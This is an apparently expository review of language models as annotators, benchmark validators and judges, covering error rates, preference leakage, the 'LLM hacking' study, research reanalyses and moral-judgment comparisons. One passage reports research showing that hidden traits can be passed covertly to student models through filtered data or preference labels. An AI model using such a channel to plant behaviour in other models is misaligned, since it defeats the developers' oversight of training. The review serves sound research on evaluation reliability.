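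Models now help to build tests as well as grade them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with intended answers, and its builders usually pay people to check those answers. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, examined what happens when a model checks them instead. They used minimal pairs. Each pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, and only one of the sentences is supposed to be acceptable. A language model under test gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

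About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 had judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. In about 6% of the pairs, at most half of the people had chosen the intended sentence, and a good checker should find those pairs. A checker that approved every English pair would agree with people about 94.5% of the time but find none of the bad ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna chose the same sentence as the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. However, they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, while a single person found 47%.

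The models' false alarms did more damage. In the main test, Gemini rated each sentence separately, and the filter flagged a pair if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. Tang and Qu then tested ten small open models on all the pairs. Among the pairs that people supported, the small models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those Gemini had flagged than on the rest. Deleting the flagged pairs raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged.

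In one French pair, a complaint about what had taken up half of a programme uses either "copinages" (cronyism) or "plugs", an English loanword. The native speakers mostly chose "copinages" (92%). Six of the seven checking methods flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the intended sentence. Tang and Qu suggest that the checking methods and the tested models learned from similar text and so share preferences that speakers don't have, though they show only that the errors coincide.

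The effect arises partly because some pairs are hard for everyone. Pairs that one person rejected but other people supported were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. Gemini's filter had a larger effect than this, but about the same effect as a majority of three people. Filtering by Gemini left the French benchmark 3.4 points easier than filtering by people, but the two filters gave the same average accuracy in English. In a repeat on Dutch pairs, with the methods fixed in advance, the flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder, and deleting them raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion. The models' ranking barely changed in the original test, so a benchmark filtered this way can still show which model is better, but it may overstate how close the models are to native speakers.

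Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. In the French data, people would have to read 426 of the 1,693 pairs, and only 85 of those 426 had a label that people rejected. Another 27 pairs with rejected labels passed the filter, so someone would also have to read a sample of the approved pairs.

### When the labels train another model

When a developer trains a chatbot on model labels, errors in those labels can change how the chatbot behaves. Errors in a dataset collected for analysis have no effect until someone analyses the data.

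Training on model labels, known as AI feedback, became prominent in 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. Developers had been paying people to compare pairs of replies and training chatbots to produce the kind people preferred. In Constitutional AI, a model first criticises and rewrites its own replies according to a short list of written principles. A model then reads pairs of replies and labels the one that better follows a principle, and these labels replace human judgments of harmlessness. Anthropic's character training continues this use of a written standard by rewarding replies that come closer to written traits.

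Written principles have the advantage that anyone can read and criticise them, but the judge still has to interpret them. In the usual mathematical model, each reply has a reward *r*, and the chance that the judge prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Training estimates rewards from the judge's labels and then pushes the chatbot towards replies with high rewards. If the judge favours replies with a caveat, the estimated rewards will include a bonus for caveats, and the chatbot will learn to add them whether or not they help. Random errors do less harm. If the judge would pick the better reply 80% of the time but a tenth of its labels are flipped at random, the better reply still wins 74% of the time.

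Model labels can also train small classifiers, which are much cheaper to run. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, built one to detect biased wording in news sentences. Three open models labelled 64,712 sentences by majority vote, with eight human-labelled examples in each prompt. The team then balanced the data by the outlets' political leanings and by the numbers of biased and neutral sentences, which left 48,330 sentences, and trained a classifier on about 34,000 of them. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on about 3,000 human-labelled sentences from the BABE dataset.

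They tested both on unused sentences from BABE and on a separate dataset, BASIL. The scores in the table are correlations between the classifier's labels and the reference labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Precision is the share of sentences the classifier flags as biased that the reference labels also mark as biased.

| Training data | Score on BABE | Score on BASIL | Precision on BABE |
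|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 model labels | 0.662 | 0.205 | 87.5% |
| 3,000 human labels | 0.678 | 0.174 | 91.6% |
| 3,000 model labels | 0.638 | 0.201 | 82.9% |

On BABE, the classifier trained on model labels did nearly as well as the one trained on human labels, but it had eleven times as many labels. The human-trained classifier had the advantage that its training sentences came from the same dataset. On BASIL, the model-trained classifier did better, but both did badly, partly because Horych and colleagues counted sentences with another kind of bias as neutral. They trained each classifier only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

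The classifier trained on the 34,000 labels also scored higher on BABE than its teachers' majority vote (0.662 against 0.639). This can happen if the teachers' random errors partly cancel in training, but the classifier still learns the errors they share. One of these may be a reliance on strong words. When the team inserted loaded words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences, the classifier correctly switched to "biased" 66% of the time, against 41% for the classifier trained on human labels. But it also changed its label more often when it should not have. Replacing one minority or religious reference with another, such as "Christ" with "Buddha", should never change the label, but it did in 14.8% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the human-trained classifier. The three teachers were small models from 2023, and better teachers would presumably pass on fewer errors.

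### Judges and the models that learned from them

Many developers train new models on text written by an older model, then use the older model or a closely related one to judge the result. *Preference leakage* is a judge's bias towards a model that learned from the judge's own outputs. It extends a simpler bias, found in earlier work cited by Tang and Qu, in which models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Hiding the models' names does not prevent preference leakage, because the new model's writing still resembles the judge's.

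A developer can check whether judge models favor students trained on their outputs by having two judges compare the same replies. Suppose student A learned from judge A's outputs and student B from judge B's. If judge A prefers student A in 60% of comparisons and judge B prefers it in 45%, the quality of the replies can't explain the 15-point difference. The difference doesn't show which judge is wrong, or whether both are. To find that out, the developer needs people to judge some of the same replies without knowing which student wrote them.

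A model may also pass on traits that are not visible in the data. In the usual experiment, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) adapts, researchers train a teacher model to prefer a particular animal. The teacher then writes sequences of numbers, the researchers filter them, and a student model trains on the rest. The student can end up with the same preference even though the numbers have no visible connection to animals. Researchers also train comparison students on numbers from an unaltered teacher to measure how much of the preference was already there.

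These experiments mostly concern model-generated text, and in the original form the student has to be closely related to the teacher. Labels and selection carry less information, but they aren't necessarily safe. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method for filtering ordinary pairs of replies in which the better one is already marked. The method keeps the pairs for which a hidden instruction most increases a teacher's preference for the marked reply. These pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but training on them produces the behaviour it describes, even in student models unrelated to the teacher. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) shows that a biased judge can pass traits to a neutral student through its preference labels alone, mainly when the researchers could read the judge's exact probabilities.

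## How labelling errors change a study's conclusions

Studies usually report a percentage, such as the share of posts that are hateful, or a difference between groups of posts, rather than individual labels. Labelling errors affect these two kinds of result differently, and the miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f* are enough to work out both effects.

Multiplying out the formula for measured prevalence, *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, and collecting the terms in *p* gives

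measured prevalence = *f* + *p*(1 − *m* − *f*).

A study of a collection with no hateful posts would still report a prevalence of *f*. Each percentage point of true hate speech adds only 1 − *m* − *f* points to the reported prevalence.

In Kotte's hate-speech task, Zephyr's estimate matched the true 43% only because the effects of its miss rate (*m* = 31.6%) and false alarm rate (*f* = 23.9%) cancelled out. They cancel out when the true prevalence equals *f* / (*m* + *f*). With the same error rates, Zephyr's estimate would be 33% for a collection that was 20% hateful and 51% for one that was 60% hateful. With the other three prompts, its estimates for Kotte's tweets ranged from 36.6% to 47.0%.

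### Comparing two groups

Now suppose that a study compares two groups of users, A and B, and that the model has the same error rates for both. When the researcher subtracts one measured prevalence from the other, the constant *f* drops out:

measured gap = (*p*_A − *p*_B)(1 − *m* − *f*).

Biased labels can seem good enough for a comparison because the gap keeps its direction as long as *m* + *f* is below 1, but the gap shrinks. With Mistral's error rates on the same task (*m* = 0.051 and *f* = 0.604), a true gap of 20 points becomes about 7. With Zephyr's, it becomes about 9, even though Zephyr's labels gave the right overall percentage. A smaller gap is harder to detect. If the true figures were 33% and 53%, a study using Mistral's labels would need six to seven times as many posts as one using error-free labels to have the same chance of finding the difference.

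Unequal error rates are worse because they can create a gap where there isn't one. If both groups have the same true prevalence *p*, then

measured gap = (1 − *p*)(*f*_A − *f*_B) − *p*(*m*_A − *m*_B).

Suppose that 30% of the posts in each group are hateful and the model misses 20% of those in both groups, but it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts in group A and 20% in group B. The study will report that 31% of the posts in A and 38% in B are hateful, although the true rates are equal. With 1,000 posts per group, a standard test gives this difference a p value of about 0.001, and researchers conventionally call a result *significant* if the p value is below 0.05. (The p value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if chance in the choice of posts were the only cause.) Collecting more posts would only make the false difference look more certain.

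If 35% of A's posts and 30% of B's were hateful, the same error rates would produce estimates of 34.5% for A and 38% for B, so the study would wrongly conclude that B was the more hateful group.

Random slips are equally likely in both of the groups a study compares, so they mostly shrink the measured difference between them. A misunderstanding of the codebook can shrink or widen it. A model that counts all profanity as hateful will distort a comparison if one group swears more than the other. Value bias is especially dangerous because the stances a model acquires tend to concern parties, religions and nationalities, which social scientists often compare. In the Austrian experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, models labelled the same statements as negative more often when the Freedom Party's name was in them. A study comparing parties with labels like these would find the Freedom Party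 more hostile to immigration even if every party had published the same manifesto. Most readers would expect that result, so they might not question it much.

### Accurate labels, wrong effect

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal whether errors are tied to a group. The labels that produced the false 7-point gap are 83.5% accurate. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates a more striking case, in which a researcher uses an annotator to find side effects of a new antibiotic in 10,000 patients' notes. Half of the patients received the antibiotic, which multiplies the odds of a side effect by 2.7. The table shows what the researcher would conclude with each of three simulated annotators.

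| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85% | × 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | about 94% | × 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the old | about 94% | × 4.2 |

(Yang and Wang give the results as logistic regression coefficients of 0.62, 0.37 and 1.43, against a true value of 1. The table converts them to odds.)

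The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. The other two are equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other much more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to make this point, so the simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

### The "LLM hacking" study

Baumann and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions in practice. They call a wrong conclusion *LLM hacking* if the choice of configuration caused it, intentionally or not. The name comes from *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

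They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets. The tasks included judging whether a comment is polite, whether a news article leans left or right, and which issue a survey respondent has named. They dropped items on which the human annotators had disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct. Then 18 models labelled the items with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The models ranged from Llama, Qwen and Gemma versions with about a billion parameters up to GPT-4o.

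To turn labels into conclusions, Baumann and colleagues wrote 2,361 hypotheses. Each one splits a dataset into two groups and asks whether some label is more common in one of them. For example, do Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing statements on the economy than Labour ones? They tested every hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each configuration's labels, and compared the results. The comparison can go wrong in four ways:

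- *Type I error*: the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels don't.
- *Type II error*: the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels don't.
- *Type S error* (for sign): both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- *Type M error* (for magnitude): both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of a different size.

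The overall rate of wrong conclusions is the average of the Type I rate and the combined rate of Types II and S, so hypotheses with and without a true difference have equal weight. It excludes Type M errors. The table shows five of the results, in per cent.

| Source of labels | Wrong conclusions | Type I | Type II | Type S | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 40.5 |
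| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 77.1 |
| Random labels | 52.6 | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | – |

Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion almost a third of the time. When GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was within 10% of the true size in only 2.7% of cases.

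Labels assigned at random (bottom row) hid nearly every true difference but produced a false one just 8% of the time, because errors unrelated to the groups create a gap between them only by chance. GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference 26% of the time, which suggests that its error rates often differed between the groups.

Another part of the 26% probably comes from results just short of significance. If the human labels give a p value of 0.06, changing a few of them can push it below 0.05. To allow for this, Baumann and colleagues corrupted the human labels at random until their F1 score matched a model's. On several tasks, some models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the randomly corrupted ones.

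The choice of groups may have contributed. Just under half of the hypotheses grouped texts by recorded facts, such as the author's gender or party. The others compared texts that contain a keyword, such as "economy", with texts that don't. A model that reacts to individual words is likely to make different errors in two groups defined by a word, so these splits may be harder for models than those in a typical study.

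### What predicted a wrong conclusion

The risk varied greatly by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and on how tweets frame an issue. More accurate labels generally carried less risk, but the correlation between accuracy and risk ranged from −0.46 to almost zero, depending on the task. On one task about essays, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

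Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to find out which factors mattered most in whether a conclusion was wrong. It explains only 15.4% of the variation. Low figures are common when the outcome is yes or no, but this one means that a researcher could not have predicted most of the errors from the factors the regression included. The table breaks down the variation it did explain.

| Factor | Share of the explained variation |
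|---|---|
| Whether the analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The task | 20.8% |
| Distance of the p value from 0.05 | 10.2% |
| Accuracy of the labels (F1) | 7.7% |
| The model | 2.5% |
| Examples in the prompt, or a more detailed prompt | about 0.1% |

(The remaining 2% reflects the fact that accuracy matters more for some tasks and models than for others.)

Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. This is partly unavoidable, because a borderline result could also change if different people did the labelling. But errors were also common far from the threshold, so a very low p value does not guarantee that a difference is real.

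The study found no significant relationship between how well the human annotators agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions on it. Baumann and colleagues infer that high human agreement doesn't make a task safe to automate. That may be right, but their data are a weak test of it because they had dropped the items people disagreed on. As a result, agreement was perfect for most of the tasks where they could calculate it, which leaves little variation to compare.

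### Choosing a configuration to get a result

A dishonest researcher could try many configurations and report only the one that gives the desired result. With 18 models and at least five prompts per task, Baumann and colleagues had 90 or more configurations for each hypothesis. They counted how often at least one of them would have served:

| Desired result | All 18 models | Seven best models |
|---|---|---|
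| A significant difference where there is none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| No significant difference where there is one | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A significant difference in the wrong direction | 68.3% | – |

They summarise this by saying that a handful of prompt paraphrases can make virtually anything look significant. But the figures in the table also depend on a free choice of model, and a large number of attempts would produce false positives even with a sound instrument. If each of 90 configurations had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^90 ≈ 99%. This is only a rough comparison, because real configurations are far from independent, and two prompts given to the same model produce mostly the same labels.

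Researchers can now cheaply try different models and prompts until they get the result they want, because relabelling the data no longer requires hiring more people. This manipulation is also hard to detect afterwards, since anyone who reruns the reported model with the reported prompt will probably get the reported result.

In the regression, prompts with examples or more detail were safer on average, but only very slightly, so polishing the prompt offers an honest researcher little protection. Rewording a prompt can still push the result for a particular hypothesis across the significance threshold, which lets a dishonest researcher cheat by trying different wordings. Nobody can predict the direction of the change without running the prompt. Correcting the estimates with human labels does reduce false positives, but it also makes researchers miss more true differences.

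### Relabelling published studies

Baumann and colleagues generated their hypotheses in bulk, including many that no researcher would have proposed. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) took a more realistic approach, replacing the labels in 14 published political science papers from 2018 to 2025 and rerunning the original analyses. They used 15 models and over 300 million labels. *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a short summary of the project, reports that the new estimate differed from the original in sign or significance in 37% of cases. Some estimates went from strongly negative to strongly positive when only the model changed.

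That figure is close to what we would expect from the LLM hacking study. If most of the published results were significant, the relevant errors are Types II and S, which total 36% for GPT-4o. But a changed conclusion is not always wrong, because the original labels can also be mistaken, whether they came from people or, as some did, from trained classifiers. Agreement between the models and the original labels was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.12 and 0.41, partly because many categories were rare.

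Models did best when the evidence was explicit in the text and worst when they had to infer it. Yang (2025) adds that the models agreed more with the original labels on tasks where they agreed more with one another.

Two further reanalyses by Yang and Wang show the difference between a distorted effect size and a reversed result. The first used a trial by Kim and colleagues (2021) of a literacy programme for 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which trained raters had scored the children's essays. With the human scores, the programme's effect on writing about social studies was 0.44. When eight models scored the same essays, each model's scores gave a significant positive effect, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human estimate, even though its scores correlated less strongly with the human scores (0.65) than those of the best-correlated model (0.73).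 A policymaker using any of the models would conclude that the programme helps, but might misjudge whether it is worth its price.

The second reanalysis concerned Russian state television. Rozenas and Stukal (2019) had found that news reports were more likely to mention Russian officials when the economic news was good than when it was bad, by about 24 percentage points. Some of the eight models reproduced this finding, but two others, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, gave the opposite result, with officials more likely to appear alongside bad news. Gemma's labels differed from those of gpt-oss-120B, which had supported the original finding, on half of the news fragments.

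Disagreement on that scale suggests that the models applied different definitions of the category. The task was to decide whether a report attributed the news to Russian officials, and a report may name a minister without saying that the minister caused anything. If one model counts every mention and another counts only explicit credit or blame, they are measuring different things, and both results could be correct under their own definitions. The study would then need a clearer codebook, and using a better model would not be a substitute.

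### Uncertain human labels and newer models

All of these studies use the original labels as the standard, so they can't separate a model's mistake from a human one. Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, independently apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. Replacing one careful person with another would therefore change about as many labels as replacing that person with a recent model. Some of the 37% of conclusions that changed might also have changed with a second human team.

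Even when agreement is equal, one replacement can bias a study more than the other. Two people may disagree on 15% of posts in no particular direction, while a model disagrees with both of them, also on 15%, but mostly on posts from one party. The agreement scores could be the same, but only the model's errors would create a false gap between the parties. Nakamura and colleagues did not rerun the original studies' analyses, so their results don't show how often this happens. The students had received no training and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more.

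The other limitation is the age of the models. GPT-4o, the best model in the LLM hacking study, dates from 2024. Larger models led to wrong conclusions less often. Llama's rate of wrong conclusions fell by 13.6 percentage points from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but by only another 5 from 8 to 70 billion.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 20 newer models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, on two tasks where the correct result is known without human labels. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews as written by AI or not. The reviews date from 2020, before public chatbots, so the correct share is 0%. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day on which the person had eaten fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second day should come out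 lower about half the time. The researchers ran each model in 11 configurations, some with deliberately leading instructions, and counted a result as false if it was at least 3 percentage points too high.

On the peer reviews, this happened in 23 runs, the worst of which labelled 13% of the reviews as AI-written. But the five most recent models never went above 2% in any usable configuration, so the problem has nearly disappeared, at least on this task.

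The food diaries gave 44 false results in about 180 usable runs. Most of these are weak evidence of manipulation, because tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% almost a third of the time. A conventional significance test requires 59%, which only two runs reached, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results can't be compared directly with those of the LLM hacking study, though they look much better, because the food diaries don't involve a contested concept like hate speech or groups on which a model might have acquired a stance.

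Thomas and colleagues also checked whether a configuration that produced a false result with one model would do so with the next model released. The false result usually disappeared, in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They therefore propose that researchers publish their prompt and analysis plan in advance, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. In the period they studied, this would have meant an average wait of about two weeks. The 73% success rate for the diaries is about what chance would give, since three-quarters of all runs showed no false result. That still supports the proposal, because a researcher trying to cheat would gain almost nothing by picking the most favourable configuration in advance.

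The proposal offers less protection against a bias that successive models share. Even a small bias of this kind can mislead when the sample is large. If the true figure is 50%, a result of 53% is well within the range of chance on 100 food diaries, but on 10,000 it is six standard errors from the truth, and researchers would report it as a discovery.

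## Which human judgments should be the standard

Miss rates and false alarm rates depend on which human labels researchers treat as correct. For some texts, that choice is hard to defend. In a speech to the United Nations, the Maldives described global warming as a threat to "the very survival of our people". If a codebook asks whether the speech treats climate change as a security issue, two careful readers could disagree. If a model's label matches only one of theirs, the label is not obviously wrong.

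Whether people's labels should be the standard depends on what researchers want to measure. If they define their own construct, such as a protest with at least fifty participants, the definition is the standard, and an annotator who ignores it is wrong, whether human or model. If they want to know how many people find a comment offensive, people's reactions are the standard, and no expert can overrule them. Moral questions are harder, because neither a definition nor a count of opinions settles whether a lie was excusable.

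*AI and Research Methods*, a chapter on political science, argues that human coding becomes a less secure standard as models match or exceed people on some tasks. The argument mainly concerns constructs that researchers define themselves, and the best evidence for it also comes from those constructs.

### People and models under the same rules

Nakamura and colleagues argue, based on data from 14 political science studies, that a human label should not automatically take priority over a model's. From each study they took one yes-or-no concept, such as whether a World Bank loan condition concerns fiscal policy, and drew 100 texts at random. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labeled the texts themselves. They avoided discussing difficult cases because that would have given them information that the 13 models lacked.

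| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Students with each other (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with students, except Mistral 7B (alpha) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models with one student, when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models with one student, when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

On the tasks with lower agreement, too, recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The last two rows show that people and models had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders to models.

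Expertise did not remove the ambiguity. Five specialists with doctorates labelled texts from two of the studies, half of them those on which the models agreed most and half those on which they agreed least. The specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, which is not much better than chance, and the students' figures were the same.

The 165 crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one study, again half easy and half contested for the models. Their average alpha with the students was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models came closer to the students in 11 of the 14 studies. A team that used crowd labels as its standard would therefore have tested its model against judgments quite different from the students'.

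Clearer rules helped most annotators. In one task, based on advice to American presidents during Cold War crises, the codebook was underspecified and agreement among the students was only about 0.27 (alpha). After the team added explicit rules for inclusion, exclusion and mixed cases, the students' agreement rose to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with the students at between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

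The students relabelled the same texts with rules they had helped to write, which weakens this test. The crowd workers, who had not written the rules, also agreed more with each other under the new rules (alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.36). Their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance.

### What equal agreement leaves open

A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be slanted towards one answer, and the slant can come entirely from the ambiguous texts. Suppose that 80 of 100 texts are clear, and that people and the model all label them correctly, 20 as "yes" and 60 as "no". The other 20 are ambiguous. Each person in effect tosses a coin on those, while the model always answers "yes".

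Two people will then agree on 80 + 10 = 90 texts on average. The model will also agree with each person on 90, and all the disagreement will fall on the ambiguous texts. Its alpha with a person (0.78) will be slightly higher than the alpha between two people (0.76). Yet people's labels will give an average prevalence of 30%, and the model's labels will give 40%.

So a model with a strong slant could produce both of the study's main findings. Some evidence suggests that the models tend to take the same side. On texts that divided the students, the average disagreement among the 13 models was about what an 11–2 split would give. That average could include some even splits and some unanimous votes, and it doesn't show whether the majority leaned the same way from text to text. A researcher could find out by comparing how often people and models say "yes" to the contested texts, separately for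 each group in the study.

The comparison is also easy to pass on the tasks where people agreed least. For emotive language in parliamentary speeches, the students' alpha was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Matching that level of agreement shows that the codebook failed and provides very little evidence about the annotators.

It matters less than one might fear that the coders were the authors. In three studies with comparable original labels, the students disagreed with the original annotators no more than with each other. A different concern is that GPT-5.5 helped to draft the 14 codebooks, which may have made the wording easier for models to follow. But Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise with three codebooks that other researchers had written, and the best models again did well. On the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha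 of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the students managed only 0.46. (The dataset is public, so the models may have seen parts of it in training.)

A more serious limit is that none of the 14 tasks requires the annotator to decide what is right or wrong. The closest is judging whether a sentence in a manifesto uses moral language, which someone can do without agreeing with the sentence. A model's own values therefore have less opportunity to affect these labels than they would if the task required a moral judgment.

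### The same label for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) directly compared language models' moral verdicts with people's. Three people labeled each of 500 short cases selected from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions. The cases ask, for example, whether an action is wrong, whether an excuse is reasonable or whether someone deserves what they expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the cases.

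Pairs of people agreed 88.1% of the time, so the models seem to do as well as a person. The comparison slightly overstates the models' performance because they were scored against a majority label, which varies less than one person's label and so is easier to match.

For three of the five types of case, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. Where they could choose several moral principles, the researchers measured *Jaccard overlap*, the number of principles both annotators chose divided by the number at least one chose. If one annotator picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 0.33.

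| Reasons | People with each other | Frontier models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles in cases about excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails (agreement) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair (agreement) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

(The last column also includes four smaller open models.)

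The gap between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest, since people often chose different principles from one another. The models' reasons were much more uniform than people's, and when they differed from people's, it was often in a consistent direction. In one case, a driver at a toll booth claims he doesn't have to pay because the car is stolen. All three people rejected the excuse, and two of them called it irrelevant to the duty to pay. Every model also rejected it, but because it was morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

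These reasons do not prove how a model arrived at its label, because the model generates its explanation as text and a different process may have produced the label. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat the reasons as what annotators express, not as evidence of their internal reasoning. People can also rationalise their judgments after the fact, so the same caution applies to their explanations.

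Stated reasons are still useful in two ways. If researchers are counting the principles at stake, the reason is the label, so a different reason changes the result. In the everyday cases, respect made up 25.7% of the principles that frontier models chose and 18.4% of those that people chose. Stated reasons also suggest which cases to test next. If the driver had borrowed the car with permission, someone who thought the first excuse irrelevant should reject the new one too, but a model that had reacted only to the theft might accept it. Different labels on cases like this would be much better evidence than different explanations.

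Final labels diverged more in some areas than in others. In one example, the seller of a "nice truck" claims to deserve good publicity from the buyer. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the frontier models did not. The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, so their view of what a customer owes does not represent everyone's.

### When people divide

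Majority labels don't show when many people would give the opposite answer. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They also collected 51,776 judgments from commenters, about 32 per dilemma, and kept them all. They then asked models for the same number of judgments and compared the shares of human and model judgments that called the behaviour acceptable.

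When nearly all commenters agreed, the models' judgments were close to theirs. On the most divisive dilemmas, the average gap between models and commenters was about 34 percentage points for GPT models and 30 for a panel of different models. The models often gave the same answer, usually "acceptable", however many times they were prompted. An annotator that always answers "acceptable" is 5 points off when 95% of people agree with it, but 50 points off when people are evenly divided.

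The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Supplying models with values sampled from people's explanations improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%, but a researcher needs those explanations first.

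Part of the gap may come from the method. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post in more abstract terms so that the models wouldn't recognise the forum, which meant the models and the commenters read slightly different versions of the story. The commenters also aren't a random sample of the public, and the models are now old. But the newer models that Machidon and colleagues tested also gave uniform answers, so the narrowness is less likely to be only an artefact.

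Reducing a split to one label can erase a minority's view entirely. Suppose that 20% of readers belong to the group that a comment mocks. All of them find it offensive, and so do a quarter of the other readers. In total,

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%

of readers are offended, so the majority label is "not offensive". If a collection contains 1,000 such comments, its measured prevalence of offensive content is zero, and a model that labels them all "not offensive" scores 100%.

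Majority labels also make models look better. When Nakamura and colleagues compared models with the three students' majority label instead of with each student, alpha rose by 0.08 on average. They point out that this doesn't necessarily mean the labels are more accurate, because the vote may have overruled a defensible minority reading.

The format of a question can also push a model to take a side. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions without an agreed answer, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When the models answered directly and could call the matter debatable, they were fairly neutral. When they judged two short written answers, one for each side, they picked a winner much more often, even though they could declare a tie. The models partly rewarded better reasoning and presentation, so choosing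 the "yes" answer doesn't always mean favouring "yes". But the preference label records only the winner, and a chatbot trained on many such labels may learn to favour the winning side.

Not all disagreement is worth preserving, though, because some of it doesn't reflect considered opinions. In Beck's experiments, people's hate-speech labels changed depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two, and people became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which examines evaluative language, found agreement too low for either human or model labels to train a reliable classifier. Several answers may have been plausible for the same text, but the disagreement could also have arisen because the human annotators were all non-native speakers of English.

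Rewriting the codebook can help separate these causes. If a clearer rule makes the disagreement disappear, as it largely did for the Cold War texts, people had probably interpreted the old rule differently. But with moral dilemmas, a new rule could produce agreement just as easily by forbidding one of the answers, and the study would then stop measuring what people think.

### Predicting a group's average view

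A study that needs the share of people who find a comment toxic could ask a model to estimate that share. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that a model can sometimes do this better than a human annotator, including one who belongs to the group. They describe any such estimate as

estimate = true share + representation bias + processing bias + noise.

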